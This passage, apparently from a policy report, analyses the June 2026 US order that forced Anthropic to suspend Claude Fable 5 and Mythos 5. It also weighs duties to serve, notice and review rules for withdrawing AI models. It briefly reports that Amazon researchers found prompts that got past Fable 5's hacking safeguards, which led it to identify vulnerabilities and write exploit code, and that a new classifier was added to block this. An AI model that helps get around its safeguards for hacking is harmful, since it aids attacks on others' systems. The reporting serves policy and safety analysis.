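| Joint failure exercises | Transferable | British rules already fit, though several providers should take part together |
| Notice before a model retires | Transferable | OpenAI already promises it; a law would set a minimum for every route |
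| Continuity in insolvency | Transferable with changes | Returning data is not enough; someone needs the money and the right to keep running the model |

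## Who can cut off access to a frontier model, and should there be a duty to serve?

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone because the US Commerce Department had ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them. The chips, networks and login servers behind the models were all working. Fable 5 stayed off for more than 18 days, or over 430 hours, whereas ordinary faults caused about 12 hours of downtime on the Claude API in the 90 days to 26 August.

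Governments, model providers and host clouds can all cut off access to a frontier model. A provider can close an account or leave a country, and a cloud can stop hosting a customer. Telephone and electricity companies can't freely cut off service, because they have a legal duty to serve.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of security partners. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about the findings on 11 June. Fortune could not establish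 whether the government had asked Amazon to run the tests. Amazon hosts Anthropic's models, owns part of the company and competes with it.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply, a figure that seems to come from a source close to Anthropic who gave it to Fortune (IBTimes UK, *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*). The shutdown took longer. Willison (2026), a software developer, sent Fable 5 a short message every minute that evening and got answers until 9:58 p.m. A minute later he got an error message telling him to use Claude Opus 4.8.

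The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model, but it did not require a shutdown. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* explains that export law treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore had to know each user's nationality, but it had no reliable way to check. According to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, people sign up for such a service with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location.

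All other Anthropic models stayed available.

### Why a second cloud did not help

The licence requirement applied to the model wherever it ran. AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions (Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*). Vercel, which resells access to many models through one gateway, also suspended Fable 5 and told customers it did not know whether the model would return (Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*). A hospital that used Fable 5 directly from Anthropic, with Amazon Bedrock as its backup, would have lost both its main and backup access that night.

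The cloud customers also waited longer to get the model back. When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic restored its own services first and promised to re-enable AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft "as quickly as possible".

### What customers lost

The harm was probably small, mainly because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* points out that few organisations can have built anything important on it in that time. But some software switches to the newest model automatically, and its owners may not have known they were using Fable 5 until it stopped.

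Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check their testing procedures, promises to customers and sector rules before sending the same work to Opus 4.8. Gartner warned companies not to accept the provider's automatic replacement without first deciding, for each task, whether a weaker model would be good enough. For some tasks, the only fallback was to have a person do the work.

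The order caused more alarm abroad. According to CXM (2026), Alistair Carns, a British MP, wrote that a foreign government had switched off the model while British researchers were studying it, companies were testing it and hospitals were piloting it. He named no hospital in the passage CXM quotes, and hospitals piloting a tool normally have staff who can still do the work by hand. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption, and President Trump refused, Gizmodo reports.

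Gartner also found that most business contracts did not foresee a government suspending a model.

### How the models came back

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access to Fable 5 began to return the next day.

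Fable 5 was slightly different when it returned. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. In more than 99% of cases, it blocks the technique Amazon found. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often and passes them to Opus 4.8. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. A software company that had tested its product in the second week of June would have had to test it again in July.

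Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and staff to help test them. Customers had no part in the talks. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* observes that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for reimposing controls and gave no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

### Was the order lawful, and was it necessary?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might serve a foreign military's intelligence work. Commerce often sends companies such letters privately, for example to stop a chipmaker from supplying a particular Chinese buyer. But according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations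 Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce had never sent one that covered every foreign national in the world.

Critics doubt that using a chatbot is an export, because the weights stay on the provider's servers and the user receives only an answer. According to Gizmodo, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict API or chatbot access. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog adds that the regulations exempt widely disseminated software, which gave Anthropic a plausible defence. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so no court ruled on these arguments.

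The government and Anthropic gave very different accounts. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the warning. Anthropic tested the prompts on other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one of the vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. If so, removing Fable 5 took little away from attackers. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government published no technical evidence that could be used to check Anthropic's account.

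Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that the decision was based on an evaluation of the model's risks, not on a phone call. Asked whether his bureau had done the evaluation, he said another part of the department handled that work, according to S&P Global. Some observers suspected retaliation, since the administration was already in court with Anthropic over the defence department's move away from the company's models. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about security (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

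### When a company does the cutting off

Companies have also cut off customers, usually with more notice than Anthropic got:

| Date | Who cut off whom | Notice | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | AWS, the social network Parler | About a day | Violent posts |
| July 2024 | OpenAI, API users in China and other unsupported places | About two weeks | Location |
| June 2025 | Anthropic, the coding company Windsurf | Less than five days | Scarce capacity, and OpenAI's reported plan to buy Windsurf |
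| July 2025 | Microsoft, the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy | None, according to Nayara | EU sanctions |

A company's ownership, as well as its location, may determine whether it can use a model. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on China and other unsupported regions to companies anywhere that were more than half owned by entities based in those regions. A Singapore firm with majority Chinese ownership could therefore lose access to Claude.

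Providers can also refuse to supply a rival. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, which made a programming tool that ran on Claude. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Two months later, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's own access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though it said OpenAI could still use Claude for safety tests.

Customers who sued after being cut off have had mixed results. Nayara sued Microsoft and got its email and other services back within days, before any ruling. Parler asked a federal judge to make AWS restore its hosting and lost, because the contract let AWS suspend a customer who broke its rules.

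A provider may also decline to release a model. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations in April 2026. In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies' strongest internal models could not be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use. The policy institute IAPS had argued in June that government reviews should cover such internal models, because companies use them long before the public does. Holding back a model could hurt a software company whose supplier competes with it and keeps the better model for itself, even though it interrupts nobody's work.

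### What a duty to serve requires

Common carriage requires telephone companies to serve anyone who asks, on reasonable terms and without unjust discrimination. The duty began with ferrymen, innkeepers and others who offered their services to the public.

A common carrier can still refuse customers if they won't pay, if their cargo would endanger others, or if it is full. Its duty to serve covers only what it offers to the public. A shipping line that advertises for freight has to accept it from strangers, but it doesn't have to open its private vessels to them. By that logic, common carriage would not force Anthropic to release a model it had used only internally.

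Electricity utilities usually have a broader obligation to serve. They must connect customers throughout their territory and arrange enough supply for them, and in return regulators let them recover their reasonable costs. A similar obligation would require AI providers to buy enough chips to serve anyone who wanted access, which they could not do while chips are scarce.

Both duties would mean little if companies could disconnect people at will, so the law regulates that too:

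- **Unpaid bills.** In Britain, an electricity supplier has to wait 28 days after sending the bill and then give at least seven working days' notice. Water companies in England and Wales can't disconnect homes, hospitals or schools for non-payment at all.
- **Disputes.** In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled that a city-owned utility in Memphis had to tell customers how to contest a bill before it cut them off.
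- **Leaving a market.** An American telephone company needs the Federal Communications Commission's permission to stop serving a community.
- **Danger.** In Britain, a gas network's engineer can shut off a dangerous boiler immediately. The company has to give its reasons in writing afterwards, and the customer can appeal.

A hospital that pays its Claude bill late has none of the protection it has for its water.

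### Should these duties apply to AI?

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professors Narechania and Sitaraman argue that a few companies dominate several layers of AI, including chips, cloud computing and models, and that a company present in two layers can use one to harm its rivals in the other. They propose adapting utility law to AI, including equal-treatment rules and, in some cases, a ban on owning both layers. An equal-treatment rule would have given Windsurf an argument against losing access to Anthropic's models, since Anthropic also sells a coding tool.

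American courts have accepted such reasoning outside transport. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court let Illinois cap what Chicago's grain warehouses charged. Nine firms controlled the warehouses, and farmers across much of the Midwest had little choice but to use them.

The comparison is weaker for model providers because a customer unhappy with Claude can buy GPT-6 Astra or Gemini, although it is stronger when the customer has spent months fitting its software to one model.

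Christopher Yoo, a law professor critical of extending common carriage, argues in *Common Carriage's Domain* (2018) that it works best for uniform products with simple connections. A regulator can tell whether a railway charged two farmers different prices for the same wagon, but would have trouble proving that an AI provider gave a rival slightly worse answers. Even Anthropic took weeks to find the cause of a drop in quality in its own coding tool.

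Safety is a more basic objection to a duty to serve. A telephone company connects a call without judging what the callers say, but a model provider is supposed to refuse a request for help with a cyberattack, and to close the account of someone who keeps asking. Any duty to serve would need a wide exception for dangerous uses, and a provider could use that exception to cut off a customer that competes with it. American providers might also claim a free-speech right to decide what their models write. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which treated social networks' selection of posts as expression, gives them some support.

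A duty to serve would fit host clouds better than model developers, because renting out chips is closer to a uniform service and the cloud does not need to read the requests. A rule against cutting off a tenant to favour the cloud's own models would also protect Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic could still withdraw a dangerous model.

### The more essential the model, the harder it is to withdraw

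Suppose someone reports a flaw in a model that, if real, would let attackers do £1 billion of damage a day, and withdrawing the model would cost its customers £10 million a day. On these figures alone, withdrawal is worthwhile if the chance that the flaw is real exceeds 1%, because 1% of £1 billion is £10 million.

Several years later, hospitals and banks depend on the model, and withdrawing it would cost £200 million a day. The chance now has to exceed 20% to justify withdrawal. An official who would once have acted on a plausible report has to wait for strong evidence, while the flaw remains open.

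If customers have a fallback that can do nine-tenths of the work, withdrawing the model costs £20 million a day, and the chance of harm needed to justify withdrawal drops to 2%. A fallback therefore protects customers and also makes it easier to remove a dangerous model.

A strict duty to serve might make a provider hesitate to withdraw a model it had doubts about, for fear of penalties. The provider might also release fewer models, since each release would create an obligation that was hard to end.

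Electricity companies don't face this choice each time a line develops a fault, because a protective relay disconnects the line in a fraction of a second, whoever depends on it. The N-1 criterion requires the rest of the grid to keep working without it. The duty to keep customers supplied falls mainly on the system as a whole, so no single line has to stay connected.

Bank regulators do something similar. When they closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March 2023, they moved its deposits to a temporary bank, and customers could reach their money on Monday. This worked because a dollar is worth the same at any bank. Moving customers to another AI model could be harder, because a prompt written for Fable 5 may not work as well on its replacement.

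Britain allowed five years for removing Huawei equipment. That suits a risk that might develop slowly, but it would be far too long for cutting off access to a model that was already helping attackers.

American nuclear regulation comes closest to how dangerous models should be regulated. If public safety requires it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can give a plant an order that takes effect at once. The owner can then demand a hearing and ask for an early ruling that the evidence was too weak to justify acting immediately.

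### Testing a narrower duty

A narrower duty would let a provider or government withdraw a model but regulate how. It would have four parts:

1. **Notice.** Customers get, say, 30 days, unless waiting would be dangerous.
2. **Reasons.** Whoever orders the withdrawal explains it in writing within a day or two, and gives any secret evidence to a judge.
3. **A fallback model.** The provider keeps an older or smaller model ready for essential customers, who have tested it in advance.
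4. **Review.** An emergency withdrawal ends after two weeks unless an independent body finds good reason to extend it.

In the Windsurf case nobody claimed an immediate danger, so Anthropic would have had to give 30 days' notice, which Windsurf could have used to arrange other capacity. For commercial cut-offs like this one, requiring notice conflicts little with safety, and notice alone would provide most of the benefit.

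The June order is a harder test. The government could have claimed an emergency, so the models might still have been shut off that Friday night. But Anthropic would have received written reasons by the end of the weekend, and a reviewer could have run Amazon's prompts on Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to check whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous. By 26 June the government would have had to defend the order or let it lapse. That would have shortened this shutdown by only a few days, but an order with no end date could have lasted much longer.

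Opus 4.8 kept working, so there was already a fallback. Withdrawing a model also leaves the chips intact, unlike a fire in a data centre. A provider can therefore load the older model onto machines that were running the newer one, if it has prepared the older model for those chips.

A reviewer could also ask whether a partial withdrawal would be enough. Amazon's finding concerned software vulnerabilities, which are irrelevant to writing a hospital's discharge letters. Anthropic solved the problem by diverting certain programming requests to Opus 4.8. It needed more than two weeks to build a precise filter, but a crude one that diverted all programming work might have been ready much sooner, and the hospital could then have kept using Fable 5 for its letters. Neither filter would have satisfied the licence requirement, which depended on who the user was, not what they asked.

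If the danger is real and Fable 5 is helping strangers break into power companies, the duty allows an immediate shutdown, and hospitals move to the older fallback model. This doesn't work if the older model has the same flaw. According to Anthropic, that was the case in June, when Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. A government that applied its reasoning consistently would have had to remove both models. Essential customers would then need another provider's model, or staff who can do the work.

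Most of these rules would have to bind the government, since in June the provider wanted to keep serving. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, proposes that Congress give the executive branch clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute.

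### Checking models before anyone depends on them

Reviewing a model before release avoids much of the conflict, because no hospital has built anything on it yet. The United States has had a form of pre-release review since 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order calls for classified tests to identify "covered frontier models" by their hacking abilities, and asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency runs the tests. The review is voluntary, and the order explicitly creates no licensing requirement.

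The export controls on Fable 5 came ten days later. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The delay inconvenienced OpenAI's customers, but none of them lost a service they already used.

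Critics say this amounts to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that no company can freely refuse a request after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

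Critics who call the order a licensing scheme are largely right about its effect, though a licence normally comes with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order sets no deadline for the government to respond and gives developers little means of contesting a finding that their model is covered. An official could therefore delay one company's model and let a rival's proceed without explaining either decision.

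Others object that the order is too weak. An essay in Just Security praises the government's tests as a basis for a workable system and argues that review should be mandatory. Another Just Security essay points out that the president could not have imposed mandatory permits without authority from Congress. The two positions are compatible, since a statute could make review mandatory and also give companies deadlines and appeals.

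Even a good review would miss some flaws, so a government would need some power to withdraw models after release. Anthropic, government testers and outside firms spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and Amazon's researchers still found a way around them within days.

American law might in time give American companies notice, reasons and a hearing, but a British hospital would probably have no part in the case. Britain could order Anthropic to keep serving British hospitals, but if the US government ordered it to stop, Anthropic would almost certainly comply. To protect itself against such a cutoff, the hospital needs a fallback that no foreign government can switch off, such as an open-weight model on its own machines.
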